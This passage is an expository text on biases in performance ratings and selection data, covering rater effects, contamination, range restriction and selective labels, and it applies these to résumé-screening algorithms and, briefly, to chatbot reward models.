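Much of the disagreement comes from each rater's general impression of a person. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) studied a large group of managers, each rated by two bosses on technical, interpersonal and leadership skills. The same boss's ratings of different skills correlated between .74 and .87, much more strongly than different bosses' ratings of the same skill, which correlated between .28 and .36.

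Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, measured the size of this effect in two groups of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. This design separates what different raters agree on from patterns across one rater's answers that other raters don't share. Those individual patterns, called the idiosyncratic rater effect, accounted for 62 percent of the variance in ratings in the first group and 53 percent in the second. The managers' performance accounted for 21 and 25 percent, respectively, and random measurement error for 11 and 18 percent.

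If these figures applied to all ratings, hiring tests would have little to predict. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*. They argued that an applicant's test score cannot predict the quirks of a supervisor the applicant has not met, so researchers should compare a test only with the roughly 25 percent of variance that comes from the person rated. A test with a validity of .20 explains 4 percent of the variance in ratings, but 16 percent of the part they consider predictable.

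Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, replied that the 25 percent ceiling is too low because it covers only what supervisors, peers and subordinates all agree on. Two supervisors also share opinions that a peer doesn't hold, perhaps because supervisors and peers see different parts of the job, and a test can predict these opinions too. Using data that Foster and colleagues had used, Sackett and colleagues calculated that 67.7 percent of the variance between people is reliable if the choice of rater is the only source of error. This is close to the recent estimates of .65. On this basis, the test explains about 6 percent of the predictable variance, not 16 percent.

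The claim that over half of a rating reflects the rater therefore depends on who the raters are. Scullen and colleagues studied ratings that people at several levels of the organisation gave to help managers develop. Two direct supervisors of the same worker should agree more than raters at different levels do. But when Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues analysed supervisors' ratings alone in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, they still traced more than 49 percent of the variance to effects involving the rater and a little over 27 percent to general performance.

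Researchers also dispute whether all of this variance is error. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, one supervisor mostly sees an employee with clients and another sees the same employee managing logistics. If the employee is better with clients, the supervisors can give different ratings and both be right. The evidence partly supports this view. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional interrater reliability estimate of around .8 for studies in fields such as healthcare, where two raters usually watch the same person at the same time. Hoffman and colleagues found that opinions shared by raters at the same level of an organisation accounted for 22 percent of the variance, far more than Scullen and colleagues had estimated, although 55 percent was still idiosyncratic.

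When a model is trained on ratings from hundreds of supervisors, their individual quirks act much like random error. If one supervisor prefers talkative people and another prefers quiet ones, the model learns the average. But if one manager rated everyone, the model learns that manager's tastes. Quirks also don't average out if the predictors reveal who the supervisor was. For instance, a model given each worker's department can learn that people in a strict manager's department are worse at their jobs.

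Averaging supervisors' ratings does not remove the errors they share. Foster and colleagues note that a shared bias against a group is counted as variance due to the person rated. The 21 to 25 percent of variance that Scullen and colleagues attributed to performance is therefore, strictly, the part on which raters agree, and it can include shared bias.

### Ratings and measured output

To check whether supervisors' ratings are right, researchers need a measure that isn't based on opinion. In 1995, William Bommer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies that had both supervisors' ratings and a more objective measure of the same people's work, such as sales or output. They found an average correlation of .39 after correcting for measurement error, and concluded that employers should not treat the two kinds of measure as interchangeable.

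As in the comparison with hands-on tests, the two measures must capture partly different things. Some of the differences are harmless. For example, an overall rating may include how much a person helps colleagues, which a sales figure leaves out. Bommer and colleagues found closer agreement when both measures covered the same aspect of the work. The correlation also doesn't show which measure is flawed, since a salesperson's figures may depend more on the district than on the person.

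### Forms of contamination

Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor tried to classify such faults in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950). They observed that psychologists treated validation almost as their profession's trade mark but had made little effort to work out how to construct a criterion. Criterion contamination means irrelevant influences on a criterion. The National Research Council, which draws on their work, gives the example of training grades that depend more on verbal ability than the job does.

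One source of contamination is unequal opportunity to perform. Two equally good salespeople will have different results if one works in a rich district and the other in a poor one, and a supervisor who looks at the results will rate them differently. Another source is the worker's group membership. The National Research Council warns that race, gender or appearance might influence even an observer who is grading a set task.

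Ratings can also be contaminated when the rater knows the predictor score. A supervisor who knows that a new employee had the top score on the entrance test may put a mediocre first month down to bad luck and give a good rating. The test then appears to have predicted good performance, when the rating reflects only the supervisor's expectations.

According to the National Research Council, Brogden and Taylor argued that contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant influence is correlated with the predictors. If the firm assigns sales districts by lottery, the district only adds noise for a résumé model, because nothing in a résumé predicts it. If the firm instead gives the best districts to graduates of a few universities, the ratings are distorted just as much, but the model will also wrongly learn that these universities produce good salespeople.

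The effect of contamination also depends on the number of predictors. When a firm ranks applicants by a single test, contamination can make the test seem more or less valid than it is, but it cannot change the order of the applicants. With several predictors, it changes their weights. The National Research Council quotes Lee Cronbach's concern that a faulty criterion may raise "the apparent validity of one predictor while lowering the apparent validity of another". A firm that chooses predictors by apparent validity would then drop the wrong one.

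### Supervisors who helped to hire the people they rate

A supervisor who chose an employee has a reason to believe the choice was good. People who have committed to a decision tend to defend it with later ones, a tendency psychologists call escalation bias. In 1982, Max Bazerman, Rafik Beekun and David Schoorman asked participants in a classroom experiment to play the vice president of a retail company. One group chose which of three candidates to promote to store manager, while a control group learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Both groups then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. Those who had made the choice recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales than the control group did.

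Schoorman looked for the same effect in a large public sector organisation in 1988. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, describe the design. Supervisors rated their real employees, who fell into three groups:

- people whom the supervisor had played no part in hiring
- people whom the supervisor had helped to hire and had wanted
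- people whom the supervisor had helped to assess but had not wanted.

Compared with the first group, supervisors gave higher ratings to people they had wanted and lower ratings to people they had not wanted, though the second effect was weaker.

This pattern may have causes other than bias. Supervisors may have recognised who would do well, or employees may work better for a boss who wanted them. Angelovski and colleagues point out that Schoorman had no outside standard to compare the ratings with. Experiments can separate these explanations. In *Bias in Performance Ratings*, Slaughter and Greguras (2008) had 210 people choose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a second session, they rated the candidate they had chosen, the one they had rejected or someone they had never considered. They overrated the candidate they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected.

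Angelovski and colleagues ran an experiment in which outside experts supplied the missing standard. Potential employees filled in a personality questionnaire, and each manager recommended one of them for hiring. The manager then received three employees: the recommended one, one the manager had passed over, and one assigned from the start. All the employees read a two-page business case and answered two questions about it, and both the managers and the other employees rated the answers. Three outside experts rated the same answers, so each manager's bias could be measured as the difference between the manager's ratings and the experts'.

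Managers were biased in all four versions of the experiment, either in favour of the person they had recommended or against the one they had passed over. Giving managers a financial stake, or having them do the task themselves, made them less lenient, but they then marked down the other employee instead of favouring the one they had recommended. Managers who did well on the task were more biased than those who did badly. In three of the four versions, the employee assigned from the start also favoured the manager's choice. These employees gave the manager's recommendation more weight than their own reading of the answers.

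Not every study finds the effect. Morrison's (2013) master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making*, reports a hiring simulation with 170 participants whose results mostly did not support the predicted biases. There was slight evidence that people asked for their input rated the employee higher than a control group did when the employee performed well, and lower when the employee performed badly. Overall, the evidence suggests that involvement in hiring often distorts later ratings, but the direction and size of the distortion vary.

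This is the most harmful kind of contamination for a résumé model, because whatever led the manager to choose someone, such as a familiar university, was on the résumé. If the manager then rates that person higher because of having chosen them, the university will seem to predict performance. The ratings still partly reflect the hiring decision, though the firm may believe it has moved from copying hiring decisions to predicting results.

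### Assessors who predict promotions

Two people can also share a prejudice without knowing each other's decisions. Richard Klimoski and William Strickland raised this problem in 1977 for assessment centres, in which candidates for management jobs carry out exercises such as group discussions while trained assessors watch. Researchers had often validated the assessors' ratings by checking who was later promoted. Klimoski and Strickland asked whether the ratings were valid or "merely prescient". Assessors who know what kind of person a company promotes can predict its promotions without knowing who would manage well. For example, if the company favours tall, confident speakers, assessors can predict who will be promoted by giving such people high ratings.

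Later results are consistent with this suspicion but don't settle it. The teaching outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* summarises a meta-analysis in which assessment centres predicted ratings of people's management potential with a validity of .53 and ratings of their performance with a validity of .36. Opinions of someone's potential are closer to a promotion decision than opinions of work already done, so a shared stereotype would produce such a gap. However, validity did not differ significantly according to whether the criterion was contaminated. Assessment centres were also more valid when psychologists did the rating than when managers did, although managers should know more about whom their company promotes.

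Assessors and senior managers can share an idea of what makes a good manager without exchanging any scores. A test for contamination that checks who had seen the assessors' reports would therefore not detect the problem that Klimoski and Strickland described.

### How contamination raises measured validity

A small calculation shows how badly a contaminated label can mislead. Suppose that an applicant's future performance, the goal, is the sum of two parts:

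goal = P + U

P is skill that the résumé reveals, and U is everything else that affects performance. A clean label would equal the goal. The firm's supervisors instead produce the label

rating = P + Z + U′

Z is something irrelevant that supervisors like, such as having attended a particular kind of university, and U′ is whatever else affects their ratings. The four parts are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The model has unlimited data and takes both P and Z as inputs.

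If the firm trains the model on clean labels, the model learns to predict P and gives Z no weight. The goal has a variance of 2, so the correlation between P and the goal is 1/√2 = .71. Because the label equals the goal, this is both the measured and the true validity.

If the firm trains the model on ratings, the model learns to predict P + Z. Its predictions have a variance of 2, and the ratings have a variance of 3. They share P + Z, which has a variance of 2, so the measured validity is 2/√(2 × 3) = .82. The predictions share only P with the goal, so the true validity is 1/√(2 × 2) = .50. The contamination has lowered G in the ceiling G·R_e from 1 to .71.

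| Label used for training and testing | What the model sees | Measured validity | True validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | P and Z | .71 | .71 |
| Contaminated | P and Z | .82 | .50 |
| Contaminated | P only | .58 | .71 |
| Contaminated | P and a trait correlated .6 with Z | .67 | .61 |

If the model has no information about Z, it learns P, as it would from clean labels. The contamination lowers the measured validity to 1/√3 = .58 but doesn't make the predictions worse. The last row of the table is for a firm that deletes the university from every résumé but leaves in a sport or a home address that partly reveals it. Deleting the university then removes only about half of the damage.

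Stronger contamination widens the gap. If supervisors give Z twice as much weight, measured validity rises to .91 and true validity falls to .32.

AI developers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, which is how well it predicts labelled cases set aside during training. In this example, held-out accuracy is higher for the worse label source. The model trained on supervisors' ratings scores .82 on held-out ratings, while the model trained on clean labels scores .71 on held-out clean labels. A developer relying on these scores would choose the ratings and would also have a reason to keep Z, since removing it lowers the score from .82 to .58 even though it raises the true validity from .50 to .71. If people who rate chatbots share a taste for long answers, held-out accuracy could mislead a developer in the same way.

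If performance and predictions follow a bell curve and a firm hires the tenth of applicants with the highest predicted performance, those chosen with the clean model will perform 1.24 standard deviations above the average applicant. Those chosen with the contaminated model will perform only 0.88 standard deviations above average, but their supervisors will rate them 1.43 standard deviations above average.

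The usual checks on a criterion do not reveal the problem. If two supervisors share the liking for Z but differ in U′, their ratings correlate at .67, which is about as well as real supervisors agree. Without the shared prejudice, the ratings would correlate at only .50, so the prejudice makes the label look more reliable. Correcting the measured validity for unreliability inflates it further, from .82 to .82/√.67 = 1.00, so a model with a true validity of .50 would appear to predict performance perfectly.

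A fair comparison tests both models against the same clean criterion, even if the firm can measure it for only a few people.

### Safeguards

Selection researchers have several ways to reduce contamination in ratings, each for a different error. The simplest is to keep raters blind to predictor scores. A supervisor who hasn't seen the entrance test results can't adjust a rating to match them. But the supervisor can still learn most of what is on a résumé by talking to the employee, so blinding doesn't prevent prejudice in favour of a university or an accent.

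Separate raters protect against escalation bias because they have no hiring decision of their own to defend. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a more general reason to use them. In his model, each evaluator has lasting preferences as well as random errors, and someone who judges at two stages brings the same preferences to both. An interviewer who favors squash players will hire them and later rate them highly, and the two judgments will seem to confirm each other. A different supervisor breaks this link unless the two have the same tastes. The new rater also shouldn't know whom the manager wanted. The employees in the experiment by Angelovski and colleagues had hired nobody, but they usually adopted the manager's bias.

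Behaviour-based scales ask supervisors about specific actions, such as how often someone answers complaints on the same day, instead of asking them to rate general qualities such as "commitment" from 1 to 5. This should reduce differences in standards and the influence of general impressions. Angelovski and colleagues cite research by Tina Robbins and Angelo DeNisi in which liking a person affected ratings of character more than ratings of performance that is easier to observe.

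The benefit may be modest, since idiosyncratic rater effects have persisted despite many attempts to reduce them, according to Hoffman and colleagues. Adding questions does not reliably help either. In an early study, Salgado and Moscoso found that two raters agreed at .45 on scales with a single question and at .64 on longer ones. In their 2019 meta-analysis, however, the type of scale mattered only for ratings collected for research.

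Averaging ratings from several supervisors reduces random error and the effect of personal quirks. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at .65, a standard formula gives a reliability of .79 for the average of two supervisors and .88 for the average of four. A model with plenty of data benefits less than these figures suggest, because it already averages over supervisors. Using several raters is more useful when data are scarce, or when the firm needs accurate scores for a small group to test the model on.

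Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. Arbuzov considers twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at .9. The random error in their average falls to .29 of one evaluator's, but the average reduces bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so it is almost as biased as a single evaluator. In the example with P and Z, averaging the ratings of four supervisors raises the measured validity from .82 to .94, while the true validity stays at .50. Adding raters reduces this kind of error only if their preferences differ, for instance because they come from different backgrounds or departments.

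None of these measures corrects for unequal opportunity, because even an unbiased supervisor may see better results from a salesperson in a rich district. The firm has to record each salesperson's district and compare salespeople who work under similar conditions.

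## When outcomes are known only for those who were selected

Even a perfectly fair performance rating exists only for people the firm hired. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, about 199 of every 200 applicants never joined, so nobody learned how they would have performed. Missing outcomes can make a good test look less predictive than it is, and in some cases a model trained on the remaining data also learns something false.

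### Range restriction

Suppose eight people apply for a job and take a test. The firm hires the four with the highest scores, but the table also shows how the other four would have performed.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Performance | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The correlation between score and performance is .75 among all eight applicants and .49 among the four hired. The test works equally well in both groups. Each extra point on the test goes with one extra point of performance on average, and each person performs two points above or below the average for their score. The correlation is lower among those hired because their scores cover a narrower range, so the same two-point differences are larger relative to that range, an effect called range restriction.

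The standard correction needs two numbers. One is r, the correlation among employees. The other is U, the spread (standard deviation) of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. The estimated correlation among applicants is

R = r·U / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

In the example, U is 2.05 and the formula returns exactly .75. In a milder case, with r = .25 and U = 1.5, the numerator is .375, the denominator is 1.04, and the corrected validity is .36.

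The formula assumes that the slope of the line and the scatter around it are the same for applicants as for those selected. The quantity r/√(1 − r²) is the ratio of the spread produced by the trend to the scatter. If applicants' scores are U times as spread out, this ratio is U times as large for them, and solving for the new correlation gives the formula. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, traces the method to Karl Pearson in 1903 and adds that the criterion must mean the same thing in both groups. He doubted that this held in the wartime flying schools. As the schools received more capable trainees but still had to fail a fixed share of them, failure seemed to depend increasingly on things other than flying ability.

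Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction, that is the question* that this simple kind of restriction distorts the correlation but not the slope. A model trained on the four people hired would learn the right line, though with less certainty than from all eight. But a developer who tests the model on employees may underrate it.

### Pilots who trained regardless of their scores

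Checking such corrections requires outcomes for people who would normally have been rejected. The US Army Air Forces obtained them from the 1,311 unscreened trainee pilots described earlier, whom it recruited in 1943. According to *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947), the planners wanted to test the assumptions behind the calculations, and they thought real results would convince laymen better than calculations would. Local boards accepted volunteers aged 18 to 27 who passed a physical examination and had no criminal record. Staff left the men's aptitude scores out of their service records, so the scores could not influence whom instructors passed.

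About 20 percent of the men graduated. Of the 520 who had failed the written qualifying examination, 45 graduated (9 percent), compared with 211 of the 751 who had passed it (28 percent). Under the normal rules, the Army would have rejected those 45 without learning that they could fly.

Thorndike compared the validity of the tests in the full group with their validity among the 136 men who met the strict entry standard used at the end of the war. These men had passed the qualifying examination and scored at least 7 on the pilot stanine, a weighted total of the aptitude tests on a scale from 1 to 9.

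| Predictor | Validity, all 1,036 men | Validity, 136 qualified men |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot stanine | .64 | .18 |
| General information | .46 | .20 |
| Instrument comprehension | .45 | .27 |
| Mechanical principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | .27 | .18 |
| Finger dexterity | .18 | .00 |

The stanine loses most of its apparent validity, and the ranking of the tests changes too. A psychologist who had data only on the qualified men might have kept arithmetic reasoning and dropped mechanical principles and complex coordination, which were two of the four best single tests in the full group. With only 136 men, some of the change in ranking is due to chance, and Thorndike warns against relying on the exact values.

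The formula would have recovered only part of the loss. The entry standard excluded about 87 percent of the men. If the men's scores followed a bell curve and the top 13 percent remained, U would be about 2.3, and the correction would raise the correlation from .18 to .39. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 136 men, the 95 percent confidence interval around .18 runs from about .01 to .34, and correcting both ends widens it to between .03 and .64. Thorndike complained that he had no formula for the precision of a corrected value.

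He also noted that the correction does not strictly apply when the criterion is pass or fail. In artificial data with a true validity of .50, the corrected values were too low, by up to 20 percent in the most extreme case. Restriction in ordinary classes was milder. Across 20 classes with about 137,000 trainee pilots, the median validity of the stanine was .41 before correction and .52 after. For navigators, the correction raised the median from .43 to .61.

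Selection on one measure also restricts the range of scores on others. When DuBois removed only the men who had failed the qualifying examination, the validity of most of the other tests fell, and it generally fell most for those most closely correlated with the examination. Selection researchers call this indirect range restriction, and it is central to their current dispute.

### Medical students who were first rejected

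Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, describe a similar experiment that happened by accident. In 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these students, largely because of impressions from interviews in which each interviewer asked whatever he or she liked. Richard DeVaul and colleagues followed them and the students accepted initially through medical school and one further year of training. They found no meaningful differences between the two groups in drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours.

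Fifty students are too few to rule out a small difference, and measures of clinical performance depend partly on teachers' opinions. Still, the interviews had evidently not kept out people who would have failed. Experiments by Dana and colleagues suggest a reason. They gave 76 students other students' previous averages and asked them to predict those students' grades for a term. Predictions correlated .61 with actual grades without an interview and .31 after a 20-minute interview. In one version, the interviewee secretly switched to random answers halfway through, and the interviewers felt they had learned just as much. The interviewees supplied only seven different sets of grades, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other settings, but the interviews clearly did not help.

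No one could have distinguished the pilot tests from the medical interviews using only the records of people who were admitted. A selection method that correlates only weakly with success among the people it admitted may be worthless, or it may have already screened out most of those who would have failed.

### The dispute over corrections

Few employers will hire people they expect to fail, so researchers usually have to rely on the formula and an estimate of U. In 2022, Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens argued that their field had been using the wrong estimates for decades.

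In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them and waits to see how they perform. In a concurrent study, the employer tests people who already work there. About 80 percent of the studies behind the best-known averages were concurrent. According to a summary from SIOP, researchers commonly estimated range restriction from predictive studies and applied those estimates to every study they combined.

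Sackett and colleagues objected that employers in a concurrent study hired their employees using something other than the test being studied, such as an interview, so any restriction on the test is indirect. Its size depends on how strongly the test correlates with whatever the employer used. Suppose a firm hires the best tenth of applicants by interview score, and scores follow a bell curve. If a new test correlates .3 with the interview, the employees' test scores will be 96 percent as spread out as the applicants'. The figure falls to 89 percent at a correlation of .5 and 77 percent at .7. It would be 41 percent if the firm had hired by the test itself. Sackett and colleagues thought a high correlation between the test and the employer's original method was implausible, so the loss of spread would usually be around 10 percent or less. They recommended leaving concurrent studies uncorrected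 unless credible information about restriction was available.

This changed the ranking of hiring methods. Many estimates fell by .10 to .20. In Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's standard summary from 1998, cognitive ability tests and structured interviews were both at .51. In the revised list that SIOP reports, structured interviews came first at .42, followed by job knowledge tests at .40 and scored biographical questionnaires at .38. Cognitive ability tests came fifth at .31. One estimate, for vocational interests, rose from .10 to .24 because the new figure measures how well a person's interests match the particular job.

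Oh and colleagues reply that leaving a study uncorrected also means assuming that employees vary as much as applicants do. They argue that this assumption is wrong for some predictors. Earlier research put employees' spread at around .90 of applicants' for personality traits, but only around .70 for cognitive ability tests. They also cite two large meta-analyses, from 1980 and 1984, in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar validities, and conclude that restriction affects both designs about equally. A separate paper by In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth disputes the claim that indirect restriction is usually small.

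The evidence on study designs supports this reply less than it seems to, because similar observed validities could also result from differences that cancel out. For example, applicants may try harder on a test than current employees do. But the objection about particular predictors could change the ranking. If employees' spread on cognitive tests is .70 of applicants', U is 1.43 and the formula raises the tests' validity from .31 to .42, the same as that of structured interviews. Structured interviews then stay first only if they also need some correction or if cognitive tests need a smaller one.

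Neither side can settle this with the existing concurrent studies, which by definition did not test the applicants. Oh and colleagues propose estimating the applicants' spread from national data instead. In 1994 Sackett and a co-author found that applicants for a particular job vary about 10 percent less than applicants across the whole workforce. If the national spread is 10 points and a firm's employees have a spread of 7, the estimated spread among applicants is 9 and U is 1.29 (9 divided by 7). This corrects an observed validity of .25 to .32. Without the 10 percent reduction, the corrected value would be .35. Sackett and colleagues doubted in 2022 that such estimates were good enough. In 2023 they accepted that norms for applicants to the specific job might be good enough, but Oh and colleagues reply that few test publishers have them.

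The fall from .51 to .31 for cognitive ability came largely from changing an assumption about people nobody had tested, although the revised list also draws on some newer studies. An "established" validity is therefore only as trustworthy as the estimate of restriction behind it, so it helps to see the uncorrected figure as well. A firm that trains a model on its own records has an advantage over the researchers because it can keep every application and calculate U directly. But it still doesn't know how rejected applicants would have performed, or all the reasons recruiters rejected them.

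### Selective labels

In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named the machine learning version of this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example was bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only defendants who go home can fail to appear in court. An algorithm trained on those cases is given only the defendant's record, while the judge could also observe the defendant in person. If what the judge observed both influenced the decision and predicted the outcome, the released defendants are a misleading guide to the jailed ones, even those with identical records.

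A hiring example shows how this distorts what a model learns. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have a credential, a good interview, both, or neither. The credential and the good interview each add one point to performance, and the firm hires anyone with at least one of them.

| Credential | Interview | Performance | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Poor | 0 | No |
| No | Good | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Poor | 1 | Yes |
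| Yes | Good | 2 | Yes |

The model's data include the credential but not the interview. Among all applicants, those with the credential would average 1.5 and those without it 0.5, a difference of one point. Among the people hired, the averages are 1.5 and 1.0, because everyone hired without the credential interviewed well. The model can't account for this, so it estimates the difference at half a point and predicts that applicants without the credential will perform twice as well as they really would. More data of the same kind would increase the model's confidence in these estimates without correcting them.

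The correlation between credential and performance is .71 among applicants and .50 among employees, but the simple correction raises .50 only to .52. The spread of the credential is almost the same in both groups, so U is only 1.06, and the correction assumes that the slope is also the same, which it is not. The example is extreme, because the credential and the interview together determine performance completely. But it shows a limit of Sackett and colleagues' argument, because a small loss of spread does not guarantee a small loss of validity if employers selected on something that strongly predicts performance.

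Thorndike gives another formula for cases in which the employer selected on a third variable, z, and recorded it. Let x be the predictor and y the criterion, let all the correlations come from the people selected, and let k be U² − 1 for the variable z:

R = (r_xy + r_xz·r_yz·k) / √((1 + r_xz²·k)(1 + r_yz²·k))

The added term puts back the part of the correlation that selection on z removed. This works when z is a total test score on file for every candidate, but not when z is an impression that an interviewer never wrote down, because then nobody can calculate the terms that involve z.

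### Three remedies

Admitting some people at random removes the problem, because hidden impressions can't influence a lottery. A firm need not go as far as the Army did. It could hire, at random, one in fifty of the applicants it would otherwise reject and count each of them fifty times in the training data. Some hiring algorithms similarly try out candidates whose performance is uncertain. The method depends on the firm treating and rating these people like everyone else, which is why the Army kept scores out of the service records. It also depends on those who take part resembling those who don't. The Army's trainees had all volunteered to skip a college course to start flying sooner, so they may not have been typical applicants.

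Where random admission is impractical, differences between decision-makers can partly substitute for it. Suppose a firm assigns applications to recruiters at random, and a lenient recruiter hires 30 of every 100 applicants while a strict one hires 20. The firm can take the lenient recruiter's 30, remove the 10 that the model ranks lowest, and compare the remaining 20 with the strict recruiter's 20. It has outcomes for everyone in the comparison because all of them were hired. If the model's 20 perform better, the model's selections were better than the strict recruiter's. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction.

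The same records can also be used to estimate how borderline applicants perform. If the lenient recruiter's 30 hires average 5.6 on some measure and the strict recruiter's 20 average 6.0, the additional ten average (30 × 5.6 − 20 × 6.0)/10 = 4.8. This calculation assumes that the lenient recruiter would also have hired everyone the strict one hired. Both comparisons assume that applicants reach recruiters by chance and that the firm measures performance the same way for both groups. Neither shows how the 70 applicants whom even the lenient recruiter turned down would have performed, and contraction tests the model only as a second filter after that recruiter.

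In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to check an algorithm trained on bail records from New York City. They estimated that following its predictions could reduce crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. The method suits courts because many cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance. It is harder to use in a firm where applicants are assigned to recruiters by department, because the recruiters then see different kinds of applicants.

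Reweighting doesn't require anyone to change how they make decisions. The developer uses the recorded predictors to estimate each applicant's chance of being hired, then weights each employee by one divided by that chance. If a firm hired 50 of 100 applicants from one university and 10 of 100 from another, each of the 50 counts twice and each of the 10 counts ten times, so the weighted employees represent 100 applicants from each university.

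This method assumes that, among people with the same recorded predictors, hiring was unrelated to how they would perform. It fails in the credential example. The firm hired half of the applicants without a credential, so each of those hires counts twice, but they all interviewed well and their average is still 1.0 instead of 0.5. Reweighting also requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of being hired. If the firm never hired anyone without a degree, it has nobody to weight, and if it hired only two such people, the model's estimate for a large group will depend on those two.

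### Responses nobody saw and tasks nobody can check

A company that runs a chatbot can record whether users approve of an answer only if the chatbot showed it to them. Suppose the chatbot drafts several answers and shows the one a reward model scores highest, and the reward model favours long answers. The short answers that users see will mostly be ones that scored well for some other reason, such as being unusually clear. Like the employees without a credential, they will make short answers as a whole look better than they are.

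Because software chooses which draft to show, the developer can store everything the software used, including the exact probability of showing each draft. The developer can then reweight users' reactions by known probabilities, whereas an employer has to guess at a recruiter's reasons. But this works only if every draft had some chance of being shown. A system that always shows its top-scoring draft gets no reactions to the others, however many users it has. Users also decide whether to react, and someone who leaves without clicking may have been satisfied or may have given up. The software has no record of the reason, so the reactions are still selected on information the developer can't see.

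Automatic checks are selective in a different way, because whether a task has a checker depends on the task itself and not on how lenient a recruiter is. Checkers exist mostly for mathematics and code, so a developer has no automatic result for legal advice or a research plan. Tasks that are easy to check probably differ from the rest in other ways too, such as having a single right answer. Reweighting can't fill this gap, because a task for which nobody can write a checker had no chance of an automatic result. To learn how the model does on such tasks, the developer has to pay experts to grade some of them.

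## Hiring algorithms trained on decisions and on later results

Hiring is a good place to see how much the choice of label matters, because developers of résumé-screening software can fit the same kind of model to the same applications with different labels. Li and colleagues did this with records from the Fortune 500 firm described earlier, fitting one model to recruiters' choices of whom to interview and another to the results of those interviews.

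### One set of résumés, two labels

Li and colleagues trained their models on 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 39,947 from 2018 and early 2019. The predictors included degrees, work history, referrals, race and gender. Both models were logistic regressions that drop weak predictors. They trained the model of recruiters' decisions on all the applicants, since recruiters had accepted or rejected every one, but trained the hiring model only on the 2,617 people the firm had interviewed.

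Li and colleagues describe two shortcuts that other developers commonly take. Some train on the interview decision, while others train on whether applicants were hired and count everyone the firm never interviewed as a failure. Both shortcuts treat a recruiter's rejection as evidence that the applicant was weak.

The recruiters' choices of whom to interview were easier to predict than the firm's choices of whom to hire. The model of the recruiters ranked an applicant they had interviewed above one they had rejected in 77 percent of pairs. The hiring model ranked an interviewee the firm had hired above one it had not in 64 percent of pairs.

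But among interviewees, scores from the model trained on recruiters' decisions had almost no relationship with hiring, and higher scores went with slightly lower hiring rates. When the two models ranked interviewees differently, the firm had hired 17 to 20 percent of those the hiring model ranked higher and 5 to 8 percent of those the recruiter model ranked higher.

### How the exploring algorithm scores an applicant

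The hiring model favours the kinds of people the firm has hired before and finds out little about anyone else. Li and colleagues therefore built another version that deliberately seeks out unfamiliar applicants. It is an upper confidence bound algorithm, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The predicted chance comes from the hiring model. To get the uncertainty, the algorithm compares the applicant's characteristics, x, with the average, x̄, and gives more weight to differences in characteristics that varied little in the training data:

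uncertainty = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

V is a table of how much each characteristic varied and how the characteristics varied together, summed over everyone in the training data. The algorithm selects the applicants with the highest scores. After every 100 applicants, it adds the new interview results to its training data and recalculates everything.

Suppose the only predictor is whether someone has a theatre degree, and 5 percent of the 2,617 past interviewees had one. V is a single number, 2,617 × .05 × .95 = 124. An applicant with the degree differs from the average by .95, so the uncertainty is √(.95²/124) = .085 and the bonus is .17. For an applicant without the degree, the bonus is .01. If the model predicts a 10 percent chance of hiring for theatre graduates and 20 percent for everyone else, the scores are .27 and .21, so the theatre graduate gets the interview.

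After 400 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus would fall to .08. If the firm still hired only 10 percent of them, their score would be .10 plus .08, or .18, compared with .22 for other applicants, and the algorithm would stop preferring them. If they had done better than expected, their predicted score would have risen, and the algorithm would keep selecting them even without the bonus.

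### Who would get an interview

Li and colleagues estimated what would have happened if each algorithm had chosen as many people as the recruiters did. In the table, "Supervised" means the hiring model without the bonus.

| Who chooses | Hired, of those interviewed | Black or Hispanic, of those interviewed | Women, of those interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
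| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The hire rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated these rates by reweighting, which assumes that recruiters were not acting on useful information missing from the data. This assumption is more believable here than in most firms, because the recruiters never met the applicants and the firm's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields.

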